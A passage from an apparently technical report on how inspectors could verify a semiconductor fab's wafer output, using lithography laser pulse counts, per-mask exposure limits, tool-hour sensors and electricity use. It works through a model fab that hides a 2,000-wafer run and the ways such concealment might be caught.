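Laser pulses tracked wafer starts more closely here than purchases of raw material did. Wafer starts in the first quarter of 2009 were about 42% below the 1.95 million a week that Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (2008) gives for the first quarter of 2008. Shipments of blank silicon fell by 57% between the same quarters, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments decline* (2009). Shipments probably fell further because fabs were using up wafers they already had in stock. Laser pulses can't be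 stored, so they track the work under way.

Still, the agreement is partly luck. SICAS counted wafers from old production lines that never used Cymer's lasers, and different parts of the industry recovered at very different speeds. The same statistics imply that starts of 300 mm wafers rose by only 24% from the first quarter of 2009 to the second, while starts at foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, rose by 62%. Cymer's 35% lies between the two, and the totals don't show how closely the number of pulses tracked the number of wafers in any one fab.

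Cymer's own figures don't agree to within 4% either. Starting from a 50% decline in January and applying the reported growth up to June gives 84% of the peak, but the company estimated 78%. Rounding in the "approximately 50%" could explain the gap, and so could a difference between average use per laser and total pulses. The counters were presumably far more precise than these summaries for investors, but the public record shows only that pulses fell by about half and recovered when production did. An inspector could use that to tell a busy fab from an idle one, but not to detect a difference of 2,000 wafers in 52,000.

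The mix of pulses also shifted slowly. Cymer repeatedly reported that immersion pulses were a growing share of the total as chipmakers moved to finer patterns. An inspector who fixed the number of pulses per wafer in 2008 would have had to revise it within a few years.

### From exposures to wafers

An analyst still has to divide the count of exposures by the number of exposures per wafer, which varies with the process and the product. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2007 gives a range of 28 to 42 layers, depending on the type of chip, and the 2012 report gives 30 to 50. At the 2012 figures, a million exposures could have meant anywhere from 20,000 to 33,000 wafers, so an estimate based on an industry average would have been a guess.

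The model fab makes a single product with 80 layers, which simplifies the inspectors' job. Suppose instead that it declares 25,000 wafers with 80 layers and 25,000 with 60, for a total of 3.5 million exposures. It actually makes 17,000 of the declared wafers with 80 layers and 33,000 with 60, plus 2,000 hidden wafers with 80 layers. Because the fab has declared 8,000 of the 60-layer wafers as 80-layer ones, the total is still exactly 3.5 million, and a counter that adds all exposures together can't detect the hidden wafers.

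Inspectors can do much better by counting exposures separately for each photomask. Every finished wafer of a given product must meet every mask in that product's set at least once. The number of finished wafers therefore can't exceed the number of exposures through any one of the masks, and the mask with the fewest exposures sets the limit:

N ≤ min(M₁, M₂, …, M₈₀)

This limit is always at least as tight as the one from dividing the total by 80, because the smallest of 80 numbers can't be larger than their average. It should often be much tighter. In the honest month with 4.2 million exposures, dividing the total by 80 gave a limit of 52,500 wafers. If the difficult layers caused most of the rework, some easy layer may have only 50,600 exposures, in which case the fab can't have finished more than 50,600 wafers. If the fab had also made 2,000 hidden wafers of the same product, each of the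 80 masks would have at least 52,000 exposures.

Counting exposures by mask also exposes the false product mix. In the example above, the masks for the 80-layer chip would each have 19,000 exposures, although the fab had declared 25,000 wafers, and the masks for the 60-layer chip would each have 33,000. Inspectors have to identify the masks themselves and add up the exposures across duplicates, since a fab may own several copies of a mask. If a hidden product had its own masks, inspectors would find exposures through masks that belong to no declared chip. The method can't distinguish two chips that share every mask, but such chips have the same patterns.

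The number of exposures multi-patterning adds depends on the method. In 2007, Cymer expected chipmakers to pattern the most critical layers twice to get features smaller than immersion alone could print, and noted that there were several ways to do it. If a fab without EUV split the patterns over extra masks, replacing each of the model chip's 20 EUV exposures with two to four DUV exposures, it would need 100 to 140 exposures per wafer. Four million exposures would then be enough for 28,600 to 40,000 wafers.

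Another way to make dense lines takes fewer exposures than the finished pattern suggests. The fab prints a set of lines once, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two strips of film for each one. The strips are twice as dense as the original lines after a single exposure, although the fab usually needs further exposures to cut them to length. An inspector who counts patterns under a microscope therefore can't assume that lines too dense for one DUV exposure took two. If she does, her upper limit on the fab's output will be too low.

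### Rework, test wafers and unfinished wafers

Fabs seldom publish how many exposures they redo, but we can calculate how much rework a fab would have to claim to hide the run. The hidden wafers add 4% to the declared exposures, so a fab that redid 1% of its exposures but claimed to have redone 5% could account for all the extra exposures. The hidden run uses as many exposures as 2,000 test wafers that go through the entire process, or 8,000 that stop after 20 layers.

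Many test wafers never enter a scanner, because the fab uses them only to check film thickness or machine cleanliness. Processing them uses electricity, water and chemicals but does not add to the exposure count.

Inspectors can also check much of the remaining rework. In real rework, the same wafer returns to a scanner and is exposed through the same mask again. Wafers generally carry a laser-marked identification number, so inspectors could use a camera at the scanner to recognise repeat exposures and exclude them from the count. If the fab gave a hidden wafer the same number as a declared one, the declared wafer would appear to have failed at all 80 layers, which is implausible, particularly for easy layers that rarely fail.

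Test wafers that run through the whole process are harder to dismiss, because each one adds an exposure to every mask's count. But if the fab claims to have made 2,000 of them in a month, inspectors can ask to see them and watch the fab break them. Inspectors can also ask to see scrap. A wafer that cracked after 40 layers has used 40 exposures and should exist as fragments.

A month's exposure count can understate how many wafers a fab finished that month, because those wafers received many of their exposures earlier. A wafer with 80 layers spends about three months in the fab, so the model fab holds about 150,000 unfinished wafers at any moment. On average they are half done, and together they have already received about 6 million exposures. Suppose the fab stops starting new wafers and spends a month completing the 50,000 that are furthest along. These need only about 13 more exposures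 each, or about 670,000 in total. An inspector who divided that total by 80 would conclude that the fab could have finished no more than 8,300 wafers.

The limit therefore has to include the work already done on unfinished wafers:

N ≤ (M + W₀ − W₁) / f

Here W₀ is the number of exposures on unfinished wafers at the start of the month, and W₁ is the number on those left at the end. Inspectors would have to inventory the fab's unfinished wafers on both dates. A 1% error in one inventory, or 60,000 exposures, shifts the limit by 750 wafers. If they take inventory only at the start and end of a year, the same error shifts the limit by about 60 wafers a month, but they might not discover a hidden run until many months after it began.

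### Counting only EUV exposures

Monitoring only the EUV scanners would be much less work. Only a few hundred are in operation, compared with the thousands of DUV light sources that Cymer alone had installed by 2010.

The hidden run would add 4% to the model fab's EUV exposures, the same share as for all exposures together, so counting only EUV exposures isn't automatically more sensitive. It is also more fragile, because each exposure is a larger share of the total. If engineers eliminate one of the 20 EUV exposures per wafer, the declared million is enough for about 52,600 wafers, and the whole hidden run fits under the limit. Eliminating one of all 80 exposures would raise the number of wafers possible from 50,000 to only about 50,600.

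A fab can save an EUV exposure by using DUV multi-patterning for that layer. If two DUV exposures replace one EUV exposure, the wafer takes 81 exposures instead of 80. A limit on output based on 80 exposures per wafer still holds, but one based on 20 EUV exposures per wafer does not. If the fab printed the hidden wafers without EUV, using two DUV exposures for each EUV layer, the EUV counters would not record them, but the wafers would need 200,000 DUV exposures. That is 6.7% of the declared DUV total, compared with 4% under the normal process. Counting both kinds of exposure makes it easier to detect a fab that avoids its EUV scanners in this way.

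Inspectors can still put an upper limit on the number of wafers by counting exposures separately for each mask, if they can show that at least one of the 20 EUV patterns has no workable DUV substitute. The fab cannot make more wafers than it exposes with that mask, whatever it does with the other 19. Proving that no substitute exists is difficult, because a state that badly wanted the chips might accept one that was too slow and gave too poor a yield for a commercial fab.

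Fabs without EUV scanners, such as China's, have an EUV count of zero however many chips they make. Inspectors would have to count every DUV exposure, perhaps 100 to 140 per wafer, on scanners of different makes and ages. A hidden run of 2,000 wafers a month would leave more evidence, between 200,000 and 280,000 exposures. But the fab would also have more layers to align and more chances for rework, and its engineers would have more reason to keep changing the number of exposures per wafer as they improved the process.

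## Measuring hours of tool use

Exposure counters cover only the scanners. If a fab falsified those counts, inspectors would need a second measurement, preferably from machines of another kind. Few other machines produce a count as meaningful as the number of exposures, but they all take time to process each wafer. Inspectors can multiply the hours a machine spent processing by the most wafers it can process in an hour to get an upper limit on the number it handled.

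### How fabs account for a tool's time

Most fabs already sort machine time into the same categories, which are set out in the E10 standard. SEMI, the trade association of the chip equipment industry, first published E10 in 1986 and last revised it in 2022. The standard assigns every hour of a tool's life to exactly one of six states. FabTime (2009), a maker of fab-management software, describes them as follows.

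| State | What the tool is doing |
|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers, including rework and engineering runs made together with production |
| Standby | Ready to run but idle, for instance for lack of wafers or an operator |
| Engineering | Running experiments, such as trials of a new process or new software |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance, setup or a change of consumables |
| Unscheduled downtime | Under repair, waiting for repair, or in checks afterwards |
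| Non-scheduled | Out of use by plan, as in a factory shutdown |

Installed hours are all calendar hours, about 730 a month for each tool. Available hours are the sum of productive, standby and engineering time, called equipment uptime in E10. Productive hours are only those in the first row.

Inspectors have to be careful with availability percentages, because fabs calculate them in several ways. Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* gives four formulas, all consistent with E10. They differ in whether engineering time counts as available and whether non-scheduled time counts in the total. In her example, a tool is non-scheduled for 48 of 672 hours. If it were available for 84% of the other 624 hours, it would be available for only 78% of all 672. An inspector who applied the 84% to all 672 hours would overstate the available hours by almost 8%, about twice the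 share of the hidden run at the model fab.

A non-scheduled tool may still be usable. Robinson describes a "soft idle" state in which a tool needs only a few qualification checks before it can run again. Some fabs bring such tools back for a few days while another is down for maintenance.

### The capacity ceiling

The simplest limit needs no sensors. Inspectors count the tools of one type and work out how many wafers they could process if they never stood idle:

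N ≤ T × H × u × r / p

Here T is the number of tools, H the installed hours per tool, u the share of those hours when a tool is available, r the number of wafers it processes per hour, and p the number of passes each wafer needs. Wasil and colleagues suggested counting a fab's lithography machines to find this kind of limit.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, make the calculation for one EUV scanner. They assume 160 wafers an hour, 84% uptime and 20 EUV passes per wafer:

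8,760 × 0.84 × 160 / 20 ≈ 59,000 wafers a year

Each scanner can support an output of about 4,900 wafers a month. The model fab's declared 50,000 wafers would require 10.2 scanners, so the fab must own at least 11. With 11, it could make about 54,000 wafers, so it could produce the 2,000 hidden wafers without buying another machine.

Newer scanners are faster. The next table uses throughput figures from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, with the same uptime and number of passes. The last two machines are still in development.

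| EUV scanner | Wafers an hour | Ceiling per scanner, wafers a year | Fewest scanners for 50,000 wafers a month | Ceiling of that group, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 58,900 | 11 | 54,000 |
| NXE:3800E, as first shipped | 195 | 71,700 | 9 | 53,800 |
| NXE:3800E, upgraded | 220 | 80,900 | 8 | 54,000 |
| NXE:3800E, upgraded further | 230 | 84,600 | 8 | 56,400 |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | 95,700 | 7 | 55,800 |
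| NXE:4600 | 400 | 147,200 | 5 | 61,300 |

All six ceilings are high enough to allow the hidden run. The margin tends to grow as scanners get faster, because a fab can only buy whole scanners and each one can now process more wafers.

An upgrade can also move a machine from one row to another. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*, the NXE:3800E arrived with a rate of 195 wafers an hour and a promised upgrade to 220. That upgrade would raise the ceiling for nine machines from 53,800 wafers a month to 60,700, and an inspector who only counted machines wouldn't notice. An agreement could require notice of such upgrades or forbid them. The export controls on China are a precedent. Tom's Hardware reports that they bar ASML from raising the throughput of scanners already installed there by more than 1%.

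The advertised rate depends on the dose as well. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* product page gives the rate at a dose of 30 millijoules per cm², and a fab with a more sensitive resist might exceed that rate. On the newest "High-NA" scanners, which print finer features but only half-size fields, the rate also depends on the size of the die. A die as large as the H100's would need two exposures stitched together. Tom's Hardware gives a target for one planned model, the EXE:5200C, of 190 wafers an hour without stitching and 160 with it.

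The 84% uptime is another weak point, because an upper bound should use the best uptime a fab could achieve. ASML's High-NA scanners happened to average 84% in July 2026, according to van Gerven (2026). *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* describes that figure as below what fabs expect of mature equipment. ASML was aiming for 90% by the end of the year and 93% in the longer term. At 93%, the model fab's 11 older scanners could make 59,700 wafers a month. If inspectors can't rule out 100% uptime, the upper bound is 64,200.

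### Half-used fabs and full ones

A capacity ceiling doesn't fall when a fab slows down. If the model fab owned 22 of the older scanners and still declared 50,000 wafers, its ceiling would be about 108,000, so it could secretly double its output.

World totals suggest that the gap can be large. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that there were about 150 EUV scanners in 2022. At 59,000 wafers each, these could have processed almost 9 million wafers, but the same essay estimates production of 5-nanometre wafers, its measure of leading-edge logic, at about 2 million. The comparison exaggerates the unused capacity. Some scanners were making memory or other chips, others were new, and many products needed fewer than 20 EUV passes. Still, assuming full use would not have given the right number of wafers.

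The ceiling is closer to real output at a full fab, but commercial fabs deliberately leave some tool time unused. INFICON's *A New Metric for the Functional Utilization that Drives Cycle Time* explains that a tool with no standby time can never catch up after a delay, so the queue in front of it keeps growing. The company, which sells scheduling software to fabs, suggests that ordinary tools with backups should be busy for about 85% of their usable time, and the most expensive bottleneck tools for 90 or 95%. Even at a bottleneck, the ceiling would be 5 to 11% above real output. For the model fab that is 2,600 to 5,600 wafers, more than the hidden run.

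The queues might give the fab away, though. INFICON estimates the time a wafer spends at a single tool, as a multiple of its processing time, as

1 + V × P / S

where P is productive time, S is standby time and V is a factor for how irregular the work is. The 11 older scanners have about 6,745 available hours a month. If they do no engineering work, the declared wafers take 6,250 of those hours and leave 495 on standby, so P/S is 12.6. The hidden wafers take another 250 hours, which raises P/S to 26.5. The average wait would roughly double.

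Eleven interchangeable scanners would have shorter queues than this formula implies, but the wait should still climb steeply as standby time runs out. Inspectors who follow a few wafers through the fab could notice the wafers taking longer than the declared workload would explain. Breakdowns and urgent orders also lengthen queues, so a long wait would justify a closer look but would not by itself be evidence of cheating. An operator who planned ahead could avoid the longer queues by buying a twelfth scanner.

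### Measuring the hours actually worked

Inspectors can get a tighter limit by measuring how long the tools spent processing. The measured hours replace T × H × u in the formula:

N ≤ P × r / p

For the 11 scanners at the model fab, the monthly hours are these:

| Hours a month | 11 EUV scanners |
|---|---|
| Installed | 8,030 |
| Available, at 84% uptime | 6,745 |
| Productive, for the declared wafers | 6,250 |
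| Extra, for the hidden wafers | 250 |

The extra work averages about 45 minutes per scanner per day across the group. Inspectors who measured 6,500 productive hours would calculate a limit of 52,000 wafers, 2,000 more than the fab had declared.

Inspectors can't rely on the fab's own log for hours of tool use. Tools commonly send status messages under the SEMI standard E116. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E116* lists the states as idle, busy and blocked, reported either for the whole tool or for each chamber, loading port and robot. Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model*, a manual for fab software, describes how the software converts idle into standby, busy into productive, and blocked into unscheduled downtime. Whoever controls that software can change the recorded hours, so inspectors need their own sensors.

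### Observing a tool from outside

The least intrusive sensor is a current clamp around the tool's supply cable. A patent application, *Characterizing and monitoring electrical components of manufacturing equipment*, proposes such a sensor for chipmaking tools. Software would separate the signal of the parts that process wafers from that of the parts that move them. This would be useful to an inspector, because a tool can also draw a lot of current while it warms up or cleans itself. But a patent application is not evidence that the method counts wafers correctly.

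The better-documented trials took place in other kinds of workshop. *An Open-Source, Autonomous Platform for High-Resolution Energy Monitoring in Manufacturing* (2026) describes a trial of a low-cost power monitor on a three-axis machining centre, a computer-controlled machine that cuts metal. The readings showed whether the spindle was idling, the table was moving or the machine was cutting. They also showed when the cutter's speed of advance changed by 50 mm a minute. This suggests that power readings could help tell processing from idling, but the trial measured power levels on only one machine and did not produce an error rate for counting parts.

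Researchers studying metal presses have gone further and used the power signal to recognise production cycles and the type of part. They trained their software on the press operators' production log. In a fab under inspection, software trained on a false log would learn the wrong labels, so inspectors would have to watch the production runs used for training themselves.

Hours of use are harder to infer from power draw for some equipment than for a press. Methods for separating loads on a shared cable often assume that each machine draws a fixed amount of power in each state. *Energy Disaggregation of Stochastic Power Behavior* (2022), which tested its method on a ship's power network and a laboratory machine shop, points out that loads with variable demand have no such fixed levels. Many fab tools run dozens of recipes with different heaters, pumps and plasma settings, so inspectors would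 do better with one sensor per tool than with one for a whole bay.

Radio-frequency (RF) power is a more specific signal. Many etching and deposition chambers use it to turn gas into plasma, and they generally switch it on for each wafer and off afterwards. Fabs have their own reason to track it, because RF generators wear out with use. SEMI's 2021 revision of E10 added reliability measures based on work done, including hours of RF power and the pulse counts of exposure lasers. An inspector could put a sensor on the line between the generator and the chamber and count the bursts of power.

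The number of plasma bursts does not exactly match the number of wafers, because one recipe may switch the plasma several times and chambers also run plasma with no wafer inside to clean their walls. The readings also drift. Another patent, *Method and system for identifying process conditions*, proposes using current and voltage to detect changes in the chamber itself, such as deposits on the walls. Such changes would make it harder for an inspector to recognise a recipe by its electrical pattern, because the pattern would change as the chamber got dirty.

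The third signal is the movement of the wafer. A slit valve, a small gate between the tool's robot and the vacuum chamber, has to open for every wafer that goes in. In *Identification of individual slit valves in semiconductor manufacturing fab*, Xie (2014) fixed accelerometers to more than 50 of these valves in a working American fab to tell them apart by their vibrations, as a step towards predicting their failures.

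Xie's thesis is the closest of these works to what an inspector would do, and it shows that vibration sensors can be installed on dozens of valves in a working fab. If each valve has a recognisable vibration, inspectors could also check that nobody had moved a sensor from a busy chamber to a quiet one. But Xie identified valves and did not count wafers, and the method used signals marking the start and end of each valve movement. Inspectors would have to detect the movement from the vibration alone or secure those signals against tampering. To count wafers, they would also need to know whether the robot swaps two wafers during one opening and whether the chamber holds more than one wafer at a time.

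Much of this instrumentation is already built into the tools. Bahadur and da Silva wrote for SEMI in 2026 that leading etching, deposition, polishing and lithography machines carry hundreds of sensing channels, including RF power and vibration. The fab owns these sensors, so inspectors could use them only under an arrangement like the IAEA's for shared equipment, with seals and authenticated data.

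An imperfect sensor can catch a 4% discrepancy, but its errors must not all go the same way. Suppose a sensor has a 2% chance of missing any given wafer, independently of the others. If inspectors have measured that rate and corrected for it, the random error left over a million passes is only about 140 passes. If they didn't know about the 2% loss, it would conceal about 1,000 of the model fab's 52,000 wafers every month, so they need a calibration run on the tools they are monitoring before they rely on any of these signals.

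### Slower recipes, idle chambers and engineering time

Hours of tool use are a poor measure of output when the processing rate changes. Suppose the model fab switches to a higher dose and its scanners slow from 160 to 150 wafers an hour. The declared million exposures now take 6,667 hours. Inspectors who still assume 160 would calculate that the fab could have made up to 53,300 wafers, so an honest fab would look as if it might be hiding 3,300.

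The opposite error, underestimating the scanners' speed, is worse because the fab can then make more wafers than the calculated maximum. If inspectors have timed the scanners at 160 an hour but the fab can run them at 166.4, it can finish all 52,000 wafers in the 6,250 hours that 50,000 would take at the slower speed. For scanners, it is better to count exposures directly and use the hours to check that the counter is working. Hours matter more on machines where inspectors can't count individual wafers.

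For multi-chamber tools, productive hours need to be counted for each chamber, because the tool's total doesn't show how many chambers were running. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, with several processing chambers, chambers for loading and unloading, and robots that move wafers between them. The fab may approve each chamber for different products. If an etching tool has four identical chambers that each process 15 wafers an hour, then in a month with 600 productive hours it processes 18,000 wafers with two chambers running and 36,000 with all four.

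SEMI handles this in its E10 standard by rating each chamber first, then the combination of chambers a process uses, and finally the whole tool. Inspectors should likewise measure chamber-hours, which would be 1,200 in the first case and 2,400 in the second. They also need to know the wafers' route, because adding up chamber visits counts a wafer three times if it visits three chambers in turn.

Chamber records can also hide capacity. Robinson notes that when one chamber fails, some fabs mark it as non-scheduled to avoid stopping the whole tool. An inspector can't tell from the log whether such a chamber is broken or running unreported. A sensor on its valve or RF supply should quickly show which.

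Engineering time is harder, because a scanner does the same work whether its wafers are experiments or products. E10 classifies the hours by purpose. As Robinson quotes it, the engineering state applies when a tool is fit for its normal function but is running experiments. The hidden run needs 250 EUV hours, less than 4% of the available hours, which a fab could plausibly claim as development. Inspectors should therefore put all processing hours into the formula, whatever the fab calls them, and deduct an experiment's hours only if they can check the wafers.

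Measuring hours may not reveal extra output from batch furnaces, which heat a hundred or more wafers at once. A half-empty furnace runs as long as a full one, so a fab that declares partly filled batches can put undeclared wafers in the empty slots without adding any tool-hours.

### Choosing a second count

A good second count comes from machines that process wafers one at a time, give a clear signal for each, and together handle every wafer a known number of times. It also helps if there are few of them. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (Agrawal, Xenos and Shah, 2023) describes a model fab that SEMATECH published for simulations. It has 275 machines in 103 groups, and its one product takes 364 steps. The groups average fewer than three machines, so inspectors could monitor some of them with a handful of sensors. A fab the size of this report's example would have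 many more machines, but its groups would still differ greatly in size.

The machines that coat and develop the resist handle a wafer every time a scanner does, including for rework, so counting wafers there would add little beyond helping to detect a tampered scanner counter.

Inspectors can count etches to check whether extra exposures were rework, because lithography rework comes before the etch and so adds exposures without adding etches. Suppose that 60 of the model chip's 80 layers need one plasma etch each. The declared wafers then need 3 million etches a month and the hidden ones another 120,000. If the fab says that its 160,000 extra exposures were rework, inspectors should find 3 million etches. If they find 3.12 million, the explanation is wrong. The fab could still say that the extra etches were on test wafers, but then it would have to account for those wafers.

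The drawback is the number of sensors needed. If an etch takes four minutes, 3 million etches a month take 200,000 chamber-hours. If each chamber runs for 600 productive hours a month, that work requires more than 330 chambers.

Polishing machines would be much less work to monitor. They press each wafer against a rotating pad, which loads the motors and makes a detectable noise. Xie's review describes an experiment by Lee that used an acoustic sensor to recognise when a polish had reached the right thickness. Polishing also comes after lithography rework, so it provides the same check as etching. If each wafer needs 15 polishes and a machine handles 40 wafers an hour, 32 machines could do the declared work.

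However, a count based on 15 polishes per wafer is even more sensitive to a skipped step than one based on 20 EUV exposures. If the fab secretly dropped one polish per wafer, it could process about 3,600 extra wafers without raising the total count, compared with about 850 if it dropped one of the 60 etches. Inspectors who can't afford sensors on every etching chamber could count polishes all year and check the number per wafer by following a few randomly chosen wafers through the fab.

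## Electricity use

A fab buys most of its electricity from a utility, which keeps its own meter and has little reason to help the fab hide wafers, so electricity use is the easiest physical trace to get from someone other than the fab. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives an average of 34.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for each mask layer on each 300 mm wafer. At that rate, the model fab's 4 million declared exposures a month would take about 139 gigawatt-hours (GWh), a steady draw of 190 megawatts (MW). SEMI's *Being "Idle" to Make Money* (2018) reports that some fabs have built their own power plants, which inspectors would also have to meter.

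### Power measured from a photograph

Analysts have estimated a plant's electricity supply from much less information than a utility meter provides. The CIA did so for the Soviet enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, using a censored magazine photograph of the dispatching office for the Urals. Lowenhaupt describes the work of his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's electricity supply from a similar office. A diagram on the wall in the photograph showed the region's power stations, lines and substations, but tape covered the names and meters.

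Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station from the way its transmission lines joined up, and worked outwards from there. He counted the dots that seemed to stand for generators and compared them with the numbers that foreign visitors and Soviet journals had reported. By his own count he used 103 references from newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from reconnaissance balloons showed where the lines cut through the forest. He concluded that ten lines supplied the enrichment complex, and calculated from the layout of the network how much power they carried. Meanwhile, CIA economists tried to estimate the same figure by subtracting ordinary consumption from the region's total generation.

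Reeves also found that a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, but he could not tell what it did. Aerial photographs later showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

A 10% error, like the one in Reeves's estimate, would be 19 MW at the model fab. The hidden run would add at most 7.6 MW, even if all the fab's consumption rose in proportion to its wafer output. A utility meter is much more accurate than Reeves could be, so measuring the fab's power supply is easier than converting that figure into output. For both fabs and the Soviet plants, the conversion requires detailed knowledge of technology and operations, which Bukharin says the CIA lacked.

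### Where the electricity goes

The 1999 survey by International SEMATECH and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, broke down electricity use at 14 fabs in the United States, Asia and Europe. Engineers first studied two pilot fabs and wrote a guide to help the others measure their own use. Outside contractors took the measurements at six fabs, and the fabs' own staff took them at the other eight, with outside guidance at three. They took single readings of steady loads such as lighting and recorded varying loads for up to a week. For loads that changed with the seasons, they calculated the annual total from these short recordings.

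The average fab drew 12.7 MW. The table gives each load's share, weighted by each fab's output, and the main reasons the load might change.

| Part of the fab | Share of electricity | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Process tools | 40.7% | Number of tools switched on, and partly wafers |
| Chillers | 24.9% | Heat from the tools, and the weather |
| Fans recirculating cleanroom air | 11.0% | Size and cleanliness of the room |
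| Nitrogen plant | 7.3% | Gas flow to the tools, much of it continuous |
| Ultrapure water | 4.9% | Partly wafers, partly constant circulation |
| Exhaust | 4.1% | Air flow set for each tool |
| Fans bringing in outside air | 2.9% | Amount of air exhausted |
| Compressed air | 2.6% | Tools and valves in use, and leaks |
| Pumps for cooling water | 1.7% | Number of tools connected |

Much of a fab's electricity use is fixed. The cleanroom has to stay clean and at a constant temperature whether or not any wafers are moving, and technicians set a tool's exhaust flow when they install it rather than adjusting it as wafers arrive. In discussing one of its most efficient fabs, SEMATECH notes that many tools also use about as much energy on standby as when processing.

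More recent sources give the tools a similar or larger share. SEMI puts process equipment at up to 44% of a typical fab's electricity. The *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, a database from the European think tank Interface, attributes about 56% of all energy use to tools and the remaining 44% to ventilation, chillers, vacuum systems and other services that run around the clock. The figures may differ partly because vacuum pumps can count either as part of a tool or as a service.

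EUV scanners have also raised the tools' consumption. According to the *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, an EUV scanner uses about ten times as much electricity as a DUV immersion scanner. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (Shintake, 2024) estimates that generating the light takes about 1 MW per scanner. The model fab's 11 EUV scanners would therefore need about 11 MW for their light, almost 6% of the site's supply.

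### How little the bill would rise

The hidden run adds 4% to the model fab's wafers, but only the variable load rises with them. If φ is the fixed share of the load at declared output, the bill rises by

4% × (1 − φ)

A larger fixed share also makes errors in the electricity figures matter more, because inspectors have to attribute any unexplained change in the bill entirely to the part that varies with output.

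| Fixed share of the load | Extra electricity for the hidden run, per month | Rise in the bill | Wafers corresponding to a 1% error in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 GWh | 4.0% | 500 |
| 50% | 2.8 GWh | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1.1 GWh | 0.8% | 2,500 |
| 90% | 0.6 GWh | 0.4% | 5,000 |

If 80% of a fab's electricity use stays fixed regardless of output, an unexplained 1% of the total could conceal the whole hidden run. The utility's meter should be accurate to better than 1%, but inspectors also have to account for everything else that changes the fab's electricity use.

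Weather also affects a fab's electricity use. A year of hourly data from one fab in the SEMATECH survey implies that cooling the recirculated air took about 10% more work at 30°C than at 0°C. Cooling the outside air brought into a fab depends far more on climate. The survey's comparison of American cities suggests that the same volume of air needs roughly six times as much cooling over a year in Fort Worth as in Burlington, Vermont. If chillers use a quarter of the electricity, a 10% change in their consumption changes the fab's total use by 2.5%, which is more than the hidden run would add if half the load were fixed. Inspectors could correct for temperature and humidity, but a 10% error in that correction would still be a noticeable fraction of the increase they were looking for.

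Inspectors could measure the fixed load by asking the fab to hold its wafers in their queues for a few hours while the tools stayed ready. The drop in power would be the part of the load that depends on processing. The fab would lose some production, and the result would apply only to that day's weather and equipment. Inspectors would still need to count the wafers that the fab was processing before the pause to find the consumption per wafer.

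### Predicting output from other fabs' electricity

Inspectors who could not calibrate the fab itself might use figures from other fabs, although these differ widely. Two of the 14 fabs in the SEMATECH survey each produced 188 million units a year, measured as square inches of wafer times mask layers, but one drew an average of 6.5 MW and the other 13.7 MW.

A straight line fitted to the average load and output of all 14 fabs gives

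load in MW ≈ 4.2 + 0.028 × output in millions of units

The line accounts for about 79% of the variation in load, and a typical fab's load is about 2.4 MW above or below it. That difference corresponds to an error of about 84 million units in estimated output, or 28% of the average fab's production. Larger fabs also have more fans, chillers and tools that are always on, so the 4.2 MW does not measure any one fab's fixed load.

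*Analysis of Energy Consumption in Fabs* (Pillai, 2011), a study for an industry group, used a larger set of 27 observations from surveys in 1997, 2007 and 2011. The 1997 survey was probably the SEMATECH survey. The least efficient fab used more than five times as much energy as the most efficient to print one mask layer on one square centimetre of silicon. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.45.

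The fabs that produced more used less energy per unit. With *e* for energy per unit, *Q* for output and *K* for a constant, Pillai found

e = K × Q^(−0.445)

with an R² of 0.76, meaning that the relation accounts for 76% of the variation in the logarithm of *e*. Each doubling of output goes with about 26% less energy per unit. A larger output spreads the fixed load over more wafers, but the larger fabs also tended to have newer tools. When Pillai added the size of the smallest features, as a sign of how modern the equipment was, the exponent weakened to −0.29 with a standard error of 0.16. The data could not separate the effect of scale from that of newer technology.

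An inspector knows the electricity and wants the output, so she has to turn the relation round. Total energy *E* is energy per unit times output, which gives

E = K × Q^0.555, and so Q = (E / K)^1.80

A 1% error in electricity use therefore becomes a 1.8% error in output. Differences between individual fabs and the average relation are a bigger problem. The published coefficient of variation and R² imply a typical scatter of about 20% in energy at a given output, if the fabs' values follow the usual skewed (lognormal) distribution. The exponent of 1.8 increases that to more than 40% in estimated output. If the estimate from a fab's electricity use is 50,000 wafers, its real output could easily be 34,000 or 73,000. Fitting the equation to predict output directly would lower the exponent to about 1.5, but the typical error would still be about 40%.

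The R² of 0.76 can overstate how well electricity use predicts output, because output appears on both sides of the equation. If every fab drew the same power however many wafers it made, energy per unit would be inversely proportional to output. The fit would then have an exponent of −1 and an R² of 1, even though electricity use would be no help in estimating output.

Errors in recorded output also bias the exponent, making the slope look steeper than it is. If a fab's recorded output is too high, its energy per unit comes out too low, and its point moves down and to the right on the graph; if recorded output is too low, the point moves up and to the left. Ordinary mistakes of 10% would have little effect on the slope here, because the fabs' outputs differed more than tenfold. Deliberate under-reporting also moves a fab's point up and to the left. If a typical fab hid 4% of its production,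 its energy per declared unit would rise by 4%, but the equation also predicts higher energy per unit for a smaller fab. The fab would therefore look only 2.2% less efficient than others of its declared size, which is about a tenth of the normal scatter.

### When output fell and electricity rose

These old surveys are also a poor guide to a modern fab's electricity use. SEMATECH's average works out at 43 kWh per layer on a 300 mm wafer. Pillai found that by 2011 the average had fallen to about a third of its 1997 level, or roughly 15 kWh. TSMC reported 25.9 kWh in 2021 and 34.7 kWh in 2025. EUV probably explains part of the increase, but the earlier averages also come from different companies making different products.

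The relation between electricity use and output can also change within a few years at a single company. Dividing TSMC's total electricity use by its electricity use per layer gives the number of layers it printed.

| Year | Electricity, GWh | kWh per wafer layer | Wafer layers implied, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,080 | 25.9 | 698 |
| 2022 | 21,080 | 27.7 | 761 |
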